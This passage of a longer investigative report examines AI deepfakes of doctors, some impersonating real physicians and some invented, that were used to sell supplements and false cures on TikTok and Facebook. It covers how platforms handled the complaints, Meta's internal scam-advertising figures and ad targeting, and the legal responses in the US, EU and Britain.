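TikTok was hosting 14 videos of him, according to eWEEK's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* (2025). The makers had taken footage of a talk he gave in 2017 at a conference of Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, and of his evidence to a parliamentary committee in May 2025. To sell supplements to women, they changed his words so that he appeared to talk about the menopause, which is not his field. In the most-watched video, the fake version of him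 explained "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks one leg out from under the blanket. In another, it swore and made misogynistic remarks.

The same account, better_healthy_life, had posted eight deepfake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England. The original footage seemed to come from a talk at the same conference, so Full Fact thought somebody had found both men there. Selbie, who doesn't use social media either, called the videos "an amazing imitation" and their content "total nonsense". The account also had a crude fake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich, in which she appeared to discuss the menopause in both an American and a British accent.

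Press reports put the number of such videos in the hundreds. Full Fact's own article gives no total, but it describes apparent deepfakes on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube as well as TikTok, many of them posted by accounts that linked to the same supplement company.

### Three answers from TikTok

The university's communications team reported the videos first, and TikTok replied that it had found no violation. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok told the family that the videos did break its guidelines, but it only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. That should have sharply cut the number of new viewers, because most people on TikTok watch what its algorithm recommends. But anyone who visited the account could still play the videos and follow the link to the shop.

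eWEEK reports that TikTok initially found that some of the videos broke its rules and others did not, while Boucher (2025), in The Independent, mentions only that TikTok found no violation. Different reports probably covered different videos.

TikTok gave its third answer after the Health Foundation, a charity that had heard about the case, contacted Full Fact on his behalf. Full Fact emailed TikTok on 24 September, and TikTok permanently banned the account. By then, a little over six weeks had passed since the colleague's email, and the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok said the posts broke its rules on impersonation and misinformation, and that it had left them up because of a moderation error.

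The thermometer leg clip shows a man in a conference hall talking about hot nights. A moderator who sees only that clip can't tell from the picture that he is an expert on child health, or that he never said those words. Full Fact could point to a whole account, in which an economist discussed hormones in two accents, and that is much harder to mistake for genuine advice. It could also publish the reply to its email. Either advantage may explain why the email worked when the earlier reports had not.

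Taylor-Robinson called the process "a faff", and few doctors could repeat it. His case reached Full Fact through the Health Foundation, which has funded Full Fact's health fact-checking since 2023.

The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1397 and dates it to 11 August, the day the colleague wrote to him, although the videos must have been online before then. The entry's two reports, a Guardian article and a summary by an American public health group, both describe Full Fact's inquiry second-hand.

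### The company behind the link

At the end of the thermometer leg video, the fake professor recommended a "natural probiotic" from Wellness Nest, an American supplement company, and told viewers to use the link in his profile. He praised its ten plant extracts, including turmeric and black cohosh, but did not mention any live microbes, which a probiotic has to contain. Other videos promoted shilajit, a tarry Himalayan substance that people stir into hot water. The links led to the company's website, which sold products like these.

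Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. In a July statement, it had already denied ever using AI-generated content. The statement followed a report by the French newspaper 20 Minutes on deepfakes of prominent French people that linked to the company. In it, the company acknowledged that some affiliates, who earn a commission on the sales they bring in, went too far in their promotions, and said it asked them to take such material down. It added that its team was small and could not monitor affiliates around the world.

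If Wellness Nest can't monitor its affiliates, it is hard to see how it could be sure that none of them ran these accounts. Some of the links contained "?ref=" followed by a code, which many shops use to record who sent them a customer. Wellness Nest could presumably have looked those codes up. The company did not answer when Full Fact asked whether the links belonged to its affiliate programme, whether they had produced sales, and whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for posting deepfakes.

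Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes. It linked to guides on choosing whom to impersonate, cloning voices and getting past the platforms' detection. The blog doesn't show that Wellness Nest wanted the videos, since anyone can write instructions for exploiting a company's commissions. The AI Incident Database names Wellness Nest in the entry's title but doesn't list it among those who allegedly deployed the AI, although it did list the shop in the Montenegrin case.

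A doctor who complains to the seller is therefore likely to get a denial or no answer. In April 2025, a podcast interview with Karan Rajan became an advertisement for moringa capsules. He asked the company running it to stop using his likeness, and the company blocked him. The account was gone by the time EBU Spotlight wrote about the case, but it is unclear who removed it.

### An advertisement without an address

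Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in Auckland, tried to have a fake video of herself removed but could not get even a refusal. A member of the public had sent her a link to it in early May 2026. In the video, she appeared to tell a television interviewer that she had invented a product that restored eyesight and that her own profession was a cartel keeping it from patients. The interviewer was a fake of the journalist Mike McRoberts, who interviewed Perumal himself for the business news site NBR a few days after she received the link.

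Jones (2026) reports in *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* that the makers of the deepfake had probably used the YouTube channel of the ophthalmologist's clinic, which has 117 educational videos. McRoberts reports in *Deepfake eye scam a 'public safety risk'* that she went to the police and to Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation. She registered the seller's site with Google Safe Browsing, which browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages, and contacted its domain host. She also told two professional bodies. One of them, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Ophthalmologists, warned eye doctors in both countries and told her that hers appeared to be the first such case among them.

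None of these organisations could take an advertisement off Facebook. Perumal thought Meta was the one that could make a difference, but she told McRoberts that she was "not able to register it as a scam" because the advertisement had no Facebook URL. *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, adds that Meta's reporting process required the URL of a post.

Both accounts seem to rest on Perumal's own experience, and neither includes a reply from Meta. Facebook users can also report an advertisement from a menu beside it, without supplying a web address, but only if they see the advertisement. Perumal suspected that this one targeted elderly New Zealanders with eye disease. She had a link from a stranger, and the link in an advertisement usually leads to the seller's website rather than to Facebook. Her complaint is therefore plausible, even if a patient who saw the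 advertisement could have reported it quickly.

Perumal told Jones that Meta's automated tools were "built for standard copyright issues, not sophisticated deepfakes", and asked for a separate channel for medical professionals. Jones's article of 3 June gives no sign that Meta had removed the advertisement. According to SmarterArticles, Perumal published "Medical deepfakes target the vulnerable and degrade trust" in the trade paper New Zealand Doctor on 29 July.

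Banks did more than the platform to stop the sales. An elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma, from the town of Cambridge, tried to buy the product, but her bank declined the payment, and she then contacted Perumal's clinic to ask for the medicine. Other patients told Perumal that their banks had also blocked the purchase as fraudulent. The seller urged them to send their card details anyway, saying it had reserved the item for them and they had limited time to pay.

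A bank can refuse a payment because the recipient or the pattern of payments looks wrong, without knowing whether the video is real, so it can stop a sale while the advertisement is still running. Perumal knew of no patient who had managed to get the product, but she would mostly hear from people who contacted her, and those whose payments went through had less reason to call.

### Hospitals as complainants

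The doctors falsely linked to Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, did not exist. Videos on Facebook and TikTok showed two people in hospital scrubs who put weight-loss patches on their stomachs and then appeared to grow thinner, according to The Independent's *NHS warning over TikTok videos of fake AI doctors*. In a statement of 9 January, *Fraudulent weight loss videos on social media* (2026), the trust called the videos fraudulent and said that the people named and pictured were not on its staff.

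The trust's deputy chief medical officer, Daghni Rajasingam, said it had checked the doctors' names and that, as far as it knew, the doctors were "AI generated images" (Pye, 2026, *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products*). Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* supports this, pointing to garbled lettering in the videos, including a misspelling of the Bermondsey Wing, part of Guy's Hospital.

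In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1405*, an editor wrote that the videos "depicted [the trust's] clinicians" and listed those clinicians among the people harmed. But according to the trust, the sellers invented the doctors, and only the hospital was real. The entry's title, which refers to the trust's "branding", is closer to that account.

When a doctor is invented, there is no impersonated doctor to complain, but a hospital can check the name against its staff list, which a viewer can't do, and object to the use of its own name. But the trust had no more success than Amron in stopping the copies. It told the British consumer organisation Which?, for the article *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches*, that whenever one scam came down another appeared. A seller can also move invented doctors to another hospital by changing a sign. A month after the trust's warning, King's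 College Hospital, also in London, issued a similar one about patches advertised with its name and logo, according to Healthcare Management's *Fraudulent weight loss advertisement warning*.

In August 2026 the Belgian university hospital UZ Gent warned about deepfake videos that impersonated Piet Hoebeke, a professor on its staff, to advertise supplements and medicines. The hospital said that none of its employees had made or approved the videos. It asked people not to respond to them or share them, and to report them to Safeonweb, a Belgian government service for suspicious messages. Hoebeke had gone to the police, and the hospital was discussing further legal steps with him, according to Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026), which relays a report by the news agency Belga.

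It was the third prominent Belgian case in six months. The earlier ones involved Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of UZ Leuven, another university hospital. The fake Meyfroidt had recommended a homeopathic slimming remedy. BVAS, a Belgian doctors' association, had issued its own warning in April.

Even people close to a doctor may need to be warned about the fakes. In the Belgian case, a physician's relative believed one of them, according to *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Taylor-Robinson said a deepfake of him almost fooled a friend's wife before her daughter told her it was obviously fake.

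A notice on a hospital's website helps patients who check it and receptionists answering callers, but it probably reaches few of the people scrolling past the advertisement.

### Where complaints stall

Doctors can't complain about a fake until they know it exists, and other people often see it first. Taylor-Robinson heard from a colleague, Perumal from a stranger and Selbie from a fact-checker. Perumal now advises eye doctors who see a suspicious advertisement to send a screenshot at once to the colleague shown in it. Radboudumc's *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers*, a notice from a Dutch university hospital, gives the public a form for reporting suspected fakes of its staff. With such a form, the hospital can collect the links and make the complaints, which also saves the doctor some work.

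François Marquis, who runs an intensive care unit in Montreal, doesn't use social media and hears about deepfakes of himself by telephone. According to *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, he reported them to a physicians' body in Quebec and to the city's police, but said he could do almost nothing except denounce them in public. One buyer walked into his unit and demanded a refund for a medicine that had never arrived. In September, Pelley (2026) wrote in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that Canadian physicians still had no clear way to get such videos taken down.

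A platform that receives a report may not look at it closely. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, traced one report of a deepfake endorsement that did not involve a doctor. A user reported the post as a scam, but Meta did not prioritize the report. When the user appealed, Meta did not prioritize the appeal for human review either. Meta disabled an advertisement made from the post but left the post itself online. It removed the post, which had more than 600,000 views, only after the Board selected the case for review.

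Facebook advertisers can pay to promote an ordinary post, so a doctor could get the advertisement stopped and still find the video on the page that had published it. TikTok's decision to restrict the Taylor-Robinson videos was also only a partial remedy, as was Google's response when Full Fact asked about apparent deepfakes on a YouTube account. Google labelled the videos as altered or synthetic, which is some help to viewers who notice the label but doesn't stop the seller from taking orders.

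TikTok has removed fakes more than once after being approached from outside its normal complaints system. After Full Fact asked about fakes of Sean Mackey, a pain specialist at Stanford, and several other American academics, TikTok took those down too. Meta told Full Fact, which is one of its fact-checking partners, that it removes harmful misinformation, including promotions of miracle cures. But when Full Fact published its article, it could see no action against the accounts it had flagged on Facebook and Instagram, and X had not replied.

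Talking to senior staff at a platform doesn't guarantee a result either. Norman Swan, an Australian doctor and broadcaster, had been the subject of deepfakes for almost two years when he spoke to The Medical Republic for *Deepfake doctors put GPs on the frontline*. The national broadcaster, ABC, had supported him with coverage, and he had talked to Meta's director of security policy and its global head of counter fraud. He said effectively nothing had changed.

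Some wealthy or well-known doctors have gone further. Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, hired an investigator to track deepfakes of him, according to NDTV. More than a year later, Full Fact still found a clip from one on Facebook, though with a label saying fact-checkers had examined it.

A court can order a removal that a platform has refused or overlooked. The law firm CMS says a case like Taylor-Robinson's may involve several rights in Britain, including privacy, defamation and passing off, the legal claim against someone who trades on another person's reputation. But to sue the maker of a fake, a doctor has to know who made it, and neither Taylor-Robinson nor Perumal knew. The platform is easier to identify. In May 2024 Michel Cymes, a doctor well known from French television, told the news agency AFP that he was taking legal action against Meta over scams that used his image.

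## How Facebook's advertising system carried such ads, and who is answerable

Beth Holland saw the lipedema cream on Facebook because somebody had paid Meta to advertise it there. In the February analysis, Atherton writes that deepfakes are "slotting neatly into platform-scale ad targeting and optimization", and cites incident 1268 to explain how they reach people like Holland. That incident concerns the system Meta uses to sell advertising space and decide who sees each advertisement, rather than any particular deepfake.

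The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1268* draws mainly on internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described on 6 November 2025. His article opened a series that won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it. The entry is about advertising, but the example in its description involved no paid ads. Hackers took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to defraud several of her colleagues in a cryptocurrency scam. One of the attached reports describes a case closer to those of the fake doctors, in which Wayne Luxon, from Somerset in England, lost £140,000 in a cryptocurrency scam after seeing a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist, on Facebook. Horwitz's article covers many kinds of fraud, from investment schemes to banned medical products. Atherton infers that it also applies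 to fake doctors, which is reasonable because the lipedema cream, Dobričanin's eye drops and the Musk diabetes cures were all advertised on Facebook.

### Meta's own estimates

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This total includes advertisements for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, though people often call them all "scam ads". Meta's staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones that show clear signs of fraud, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year.

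If both figures cover the same advertisements, Meta earned roughly an eighth of a cent each time one appeared. The "Healthy Style" advertisement for a diabetes cure cost its buyer at least five cents per appearance, so the average may be a poor estimate of what it costs to reach people with a particular illness.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

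A fall in reports could mean less fraud, or it could mean that people had stopped reporting it, which they had some reason to do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had sent them messages, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The reports concerned messages, not advertisements, but the doctors who tried to have fakes removed had similar experiences.

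Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. According to the documents, the company bans an advertiser only when the estimate is at least 95%. Below that threshold, it charges suspected fraudsters more. Meta's staff had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before the company blocked it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without being banned.

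In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails", which seems to describe a limit rather than a projection.

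### How a paid advertisement finds a buyer

Suppose a seller has a deepfake of a real skin doctor recommending a cream for a painful disease. To advertise the cream, the seller opens a Facebook account with an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta doesn't check those details, the name can be false. The seller then uploads the video, adds a link to a landing page, and chooses a budget and the countries where the ad should run.

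Horwitz tested Meta's automated review by submitting advertisements that offered a 10% weekly return on investments, which Meta's rules on get-rich-quick schemes should have excluded. Some were running within 20 minutes. He had bought them through agencies with access to specially protected accounts, where a suspicious advertisement keeps running until a human reviewer looks at it, which can take days or never happen. In an earlier test without that protection, Meta's systems shut down flagged advertisements immediately. The protected accounts belong to big Chinese advertising agencies, but there is no evidence that the seller of the lipedema cream used one.

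Once approved, the ad for the cream competes in an auction whenever Facebook has a space to fill in somebody's feed. According to Meta's guidance for advertisers, Facebook multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something, and then adjusts for the ad's quality. The highest bid therefore doesn't always win.

In a simplified example with invented numbers that ignores ad quality, a cream seller offers Facebook $60 for each sale, which it can afford if six bottles sell for $300 and cost little to fill. Facebook estimates that one woman has a 2 in 1,000 chance of buying the cream, so the seller's bid to show her the ad is worth 12 cents. A shoe shop offers $20 per sale, and she has a 4 in 1,000 chance of buying shoes, so its bid is worth 8 cents. Facebook shows her the deepfake doctor's ad because the cream seller's bid is worth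 more.

If Meta suspects fraud and its penalty lowers the value of the seller's bid by 2 cents, the cream still wins the space in her feed, at 10 cents against 8. For another woman, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of buying the cream and the same interest in shoes, the bid drops from 6 cents to 4, but it would have lost without the penalty too. A small penalty changes the result only in close auctions, so the people most likely to buy the cream still see the ad. A large enough penalty would price the seller out altogether, but Reuters does not report how large the penalties were. Stone said that tests after Meta introduced the penalties showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

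Meta estimates the chance of a purchase from a person's behaviour, such as what they have watched, clicked on or bought. Through a tracker on the landing page, it can also learn who placed an order, and its systems then look for similar people. The seller doesn't need a list of patients, because women who stop at videos about swollen legs have in effect identified themselves. Meta's staff recognised that, because of this targeting, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. Someone already deceived by an advertisement for a false cure may therefore be among the first shown another.

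The system can also select which doctor an advertisement shows. When Horwitz submitted his advertisement, a Meta feature called Advantage+ suggested ten variants, some with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. It offered to run them all and spend more of his money on those that did best. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that such tools could try "4,000 different versions" of an advertisement. A seller who uploads a dozen doctors can learn within days which one sells the most cream, without knowing why. Horwitz declined the variants, but his own version still reached more than 20,000 users and brought in more than three dozen enquiries on a planned budget of about $300.

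### Posts that nobody pays to promote

The invented doctors on TikTok mostly reached their audiences through ordinary posts that the app's algorithm recommended. The maker of such a post pays nothing for distribution, but can't buy an audience if the video does poorly. Commissions on sales, as in the Rosabella case, give makers a reason to keep posting.

Meta calls fraud without paid advertising "organic", and a December 2024 presentation estimated 22 billion such attempts a day, more than the estimate for scam advertisements. The distinction matters for responsibility because an advertiser has an account and a means of payment, and the platform has approved the advertisement and taken money for it. A TikTok account may leave no such record, although TikTok takes a share of sales in its own shop.

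### Whose faces Meta checks

Meta mentioned facial recognition in its reply to TODAY about the lipedema cream. The company announced in October 2024 that it was testing the technology, in *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*. The system checks ads that Meta already suspects and that seem to include a public figure at risk of such misuse. It compares the face in the ad with pictures from that person's official profiles, according to AAP's *Meta uses facial recognition to spot scam celebrity ads*. Social Media Today reports that Meta also asks the person, through the official profile, whether the endorsement is genuine.

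The comparison works whether or not anyone used AI, because it matches faces rather than detecting signs of manipulation. It would be useful against a video like the lipedema advertisement, which may have contained real footage of Amron, but only if Meta had his face on file. Meta's help page, *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, refers to "public figures and high profile individuals". According to Meta figures quoted in Briefly's *Meta Expands Use of Facial ID to Combat 'Celeb-Bait' Scams*, nearly 500,000 people have this protection, and in testing the technology more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it caught.

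Half a million people could include quite a few television doctors, but probably not an ordinary surgeon or dermatologist, and nothing in Meta's description suggests that a medical licence is enough to qualify. Invented doctors have no official profile for comparison. The fake Oprah Winfrey in the same video might have helped Amron indirectly, since her face is surely on file, but a seller who used only his likeness would have avoided that risk of detection.

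Meta's preference for protecting celebrities predates the technology. In 2022, the company directed its staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands because, according to one document, such scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. Impersonating a surgeon in Podgorica is much less likely to have that effect.

Fame doesn't guarantee protection from such advertisements either. Da Costa reports in *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* that the businessman complained in November 2026 about fake diabetes advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. A month earlier, ISD's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) described AI-made scam advertisements for fake gun permits, which were often aimed at older people and veterans and had reached millions of people on Meta's platforms.

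### Checking who pays

Requiring advertisers to prove who they are could make them easier to trace, and would have given Amron, Taylor-Robinson and Perumal a better chance of learning whom to sue. Google began moving towards verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90% by 2025. Meta's staff estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue because some advertisers would fail the check. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Stone told Reuters in December 2025 that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers already brought in 70% of Meta's revenue.

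Taiwan required advertiser verification, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says advertisements impersonating people fell by 94%. Meta's own tests in places with mandatory verification showed an immediate drop in scam advertisements of up to 29%. The ministry's figure covers a longer period in which Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal for reports, so verification alone probably achieved much less than 94%.

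In Japan, Meta tried to avoid such a law. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to look for fraud in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scams they found. One aim, in their words, was to make the problem "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because the advertisements disappeared from Facebook as well as from the library. The deleted advertisements did disappear from both, but the searches no longer gave a fair sample of those that remained. Meta added the method to a playbook for other countries. Counts of deepfake doctors based on library searches may therefore be too low.

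### The lawsuits

In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing the Reuters reporting and accusing it of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing users to fraud. Meta strongly disagrees. In September 2026, three users who say they lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). One of the reports attached to incident 1268 describes a group action by consumers in Britain that could be worth billions of pounds.

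None of these cases is mainly about doctors. Investment victims lose more, so their claims are worth more to a lawyer. Polish businessman Rafał Brzoska's court cases are closer to what an impersonated doctor would face, because he complained about the use of his own face and his wife's. OECD's *Meta's AI Fails to Block Deepfake Scam Ads Targeting Polish Businessman* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes advertisements that persisted despite court orders. If Brzoska, who is wealthy and has court orders, can't keep his face out of scam advertisements, a hospital doctor has little reason to expect a better result.

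Meta has also sued advertisers, announcing cases in February 2026 against sellers in Brazil, China and Vietnam. It accused Brazilian defendants of advertising unapproved health products with deepfakes of a well-known doctor. Such suits can reach sellers Meta has identified, and identifying them again depends on knowing who paid for the ads.

### Who answers for the cream in the United States

In the example of the skin doctor, the seller is the easiest party to hold responsible, at least in law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in trade, and a false endorsement of a false cure is deceptive whether or not it was made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, also has a rule against fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024 and allows civil penalties, according to the law firm Revision Legal. The rule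 covers supposed customers and celebrities who claim to have used a product, so it would fit the fake Kelly Clarkson in the lipedema advertisement better than a doctor who recommends a cream without claiming to have used it. Another FTC rule, on impersonating businesses, prohibits false claims of endorsement by a company or its staff, so it might cover a fake endorsement from a doctor who runs a clinic.

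Sellers often say that someone else made the video. The company behind LipoMax, a slimming supplement advertised with a fake Winfrey, told the Better Business Bureau that it had neither produced nor authorised such videos and that its affiliates were independent, according to FOX 5 NY's *BBB LipoMax warning*. Wellness Nest gave much the same reply about the Taylor-Robinson videos. This defence can't always succeed, because American regulators expect advertisers to supervise the people they pay to promote their products, but someone still has to prove who was paying whom.

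The doctor can sue under state laws that protect a person's name and likeness, but Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, finds these laws inconsistent and poorly suited to false endorsements made with AI. Copyright law is not much help either, since it generally doesn't protect a face or a voice. It may protect the original video, if the doctor owns it.

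Suing Meta is harder because of section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. Under this section, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, and they have applied it to paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts. It doesn't protect material that the service helped to create. Two rulings from 2024 show where Meta may be vulnerable:

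- In *Calise v. Meta*, people who had bought from fraudulent advertisers argued that Meta had broken a promise in its own terms of service to act against scams. A federal appeals court let the contract claims proceed but held that section 230 blocked the others, including negligence.
- In *Forrest v. Meta*, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over fake investment advertisements that used his likeness. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to the content. A deepfake of Forrest is also the subject of incident 1260 in the February analysis.

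The buyer of the cream could try the argument from *Calise*. The doctor, who has not bought anything, would do better with the argument from *Forrest*, especially if Meta's software had changed the advertisement. The variants offered to Horwitz included a line he had not written about earning "a steady weekly income with our proven system". If Advantage+ added a similar promise to a video of a doctor, Meta could hardly claim that all of the content came from the seller. But neither ruling established that Meta was liable.

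### What the American watchdog says about AI-made endorsers

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's own watchdog, has applied existing rules to endorsers made with AI. In August 2026, its vice president, Phyllis Marcus, objected to testimonials from avatars. The objection follows from the rule that an endorser's claimed experience has to be real. In *When the influencer isn't real*, Stern (2026) reports that industry experts think brands remain responsible for truthful endorsements and for evidence behind their claims, even when the spokesperson is synthetic.

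Protzmann, an attorney at NAD, had explained the reasoning in more detail in June. A label can clarify a claim but can't correct a false one. If the doctor never recommended the cream, labeling the video "AI-generated" doesn't make the endorsement honest. An ad also can't show an invented doctor claiming to be human and rely on a label to contradict the claim.

New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" conspicuously since 9 June 2026. The law covers only characters who are not recognisable as a real person, so it applies to an invented doctor like "Dr L" but not to a convincing deepfake of Amron. Such a deepfake already breaks other rules, and disclosing it would not make it acceptable.

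NAD can't fine anyone, but it can refer a case to regulators and platforms, as it did with a supplement seller in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Iron Rock NAD+ Dietary Supplement Claims*. A referral is a threat to a brand that wants to stay in business, but much less of one to a seller whom TODAY's reporters couldn't find.

### The same advertisement in the European Union

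In the European Union, the advertisement would have been illegal even with the doctor's consent. EU law has long prohibited advertising medicines to the public with recommendations from health professionals, and a cream presented as a treatment for a disease can count as a medicine even if it doesn't work. National authorities can act against the seller on that basis without proving that the video is a deepfake.

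Under the Digital Services Act, a platform like Facebook is generally not liable for illegal material from its users until it learns of the material, and then it has to act quickly. A sufficiently precise complaint counts as knowledge, so the skin doctor's first report to Facebook has legal consequences, and a bad reporting form can affect Meta's liability.

The biggest platforms also have to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the preliminary finding that Meta had failed to do so for scam advertisements. According to the Commission, millions of these advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU, and Meta had neither measured the risk properly nor given users adequate tools to report them. The Commission wants Meta to establish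 who is behind each advertisement, for instance through verification, and to share warnings with banks. Its example of an AI-made impersonation concerned investments, but the remedies would apply equally to a fake doctor.

The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. Meta "firmly" rejected it, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). A fine, none of which would go to people who had bought the cream, could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be almost $10 billion, far more than the $1 billion in penalties for scam advertising that the company had anticipated internally.

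Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required deepfakes to be labelled. This duty falls on whoever uses the AI system to make the video, which here means the seller or an affiliate, not Facebook. Fraudsters are unlikely to comply, since the label would spoil the advertisement, but the duty may still help prosecutors, who could punish a missing label without having to test the cream. The duty less clearly covers invented doctors, because the act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".

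### Britain's unfinished rules

British law also bans advertisements that use health professionals' recommendations to promote medicines to the public. Falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness is a banned commercial practice, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine traders for such practices without first going to court. Using a person's face without permission to sell a cream that the seller knows is useless can also be a crime under the Fraud Act 2006.

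The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to prevent users from encountering fraudulent paid advertisements. A TikTok account that gains its views for free comes under the act's other duties on illegal content. The advertising duty also depends on Ofcom, the communications regulator, deciding which services it covers and completing a code of practice. Ofcom had planned to consult on that code during 2026, so the duty was probably not yet enforceable in December. Until it is, the skin doctor has to rely mainly on Facebook's complaints process or the courts.

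### How much more should platforms have to answer for?

Meta argues that it already has good reasons to fight fraud, because neither users nor honest advertisers want it, and that criminals keep adapting to whatever it does. A company that had to pay for every fraud it missed would also probably lower its threshold for banning advertisers and ban more honest businesses, including small clinics whose real doctors appear in their own advertisements. If the estimates are accurate, about one in 20 advertisers rated exactly 95% likely to be fraudulent is honest, and at a rating of 80% it is one in five. Large advertisers banned by mistake could appeal through an account manager, while a dermatologist with one practice might lose the account.

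This is a stronger argument against automatic bans than against holding Meta responsible. Meta could hold a suspicious advertiser's advertisement until the advertiser proved its identity, instead of banning the advertiser or charging it more. This would delay an honest clinic but hinder a fraudster considerably more. Rob Leathern, who once oversaw the verification of political advertisers at Facebook, told Reuters that he had expected the company to extend such checks. Meta's staff estimated that the company could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks.

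The usual defence of section 230, that no platform can read everything its users write before it appears, is also weaker for advertising than for ordinary posts. Meta already reviews advertisements before it runs them, estimates the risk of fraud and sets a price accordingly. When it charges a suspected fraudster extra, it has a suspicion about that particular advertiser, not just a general awareness that some of its customers are dishonest. Still, Meta can suspect an advertiser without knowing that a particular doctor's endorsement is false, and a law that treated every suspicion as knowledge might encourage platforms to look less carefully.

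A narrower rule would make a platform pay if it had received a clear warning and left the advertisement up. EU lawmakers agreed on a similar rule in November 2025, as part of new payment rules that do not yet apply. Banks that have refunded a defrauded customer will be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would give Meta a financial reason to read the skin doctor's complaint. It would do less for the first buyers, who order before anyone has complained.

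National rules can also push advertisements into other countries. When verification kept unverified advertisers out of Taiwan, Meta's system showed their advertisements more often in the other countries they had targeted. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and a document from March 2025 acknowledged that the harm would also move to other countries.

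## The harm to patients and doctors

A scam advertisement that moves from Taiwan to another country causes losses there too, and money is the loss that victims can most easily prove. Beth Holland got back the $300 she paid for the lipedema cream, but Maurine Meleck lost about $200,000 to a false investment. A supplement seller can also keep taking money after the first order. In ABC's *Deepfake videos of Norman Swan are tricking people into buying unproven supplements* (2025), Swan, an Australian broadcaster, describes Janis, an Adelaide woman who ordered a supplement called Glyco Balance because a deepfake of a diabetes specialist had recommended it.

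Janis expected to pay just over A$200, but the seller took more than A$300. She later discovered that it had also set up a monthly debit of more than A$300 without her knowledge, which would have come to more than A$3,600 over a year. Many other customers of Glyco Balance, and of a slimming product sold in the same way, had the same complaints, so this was probably the seller's normal practice rather than a mistake with one order.

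There is no reliable total for such losses. Australians reported losing A$2 billion to scams of all kinds in 2024, over 25% less than the year before. Sales by fake doctors could have grown while that total fell, because one emptied retirement account adds more to it than hundreds of bottles of supplements. Some buyers also keep quiet. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, says in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) that the problem is probably more common than it seems because people are embarrassed.

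### A treatment Jonathan Shaw had never recommended

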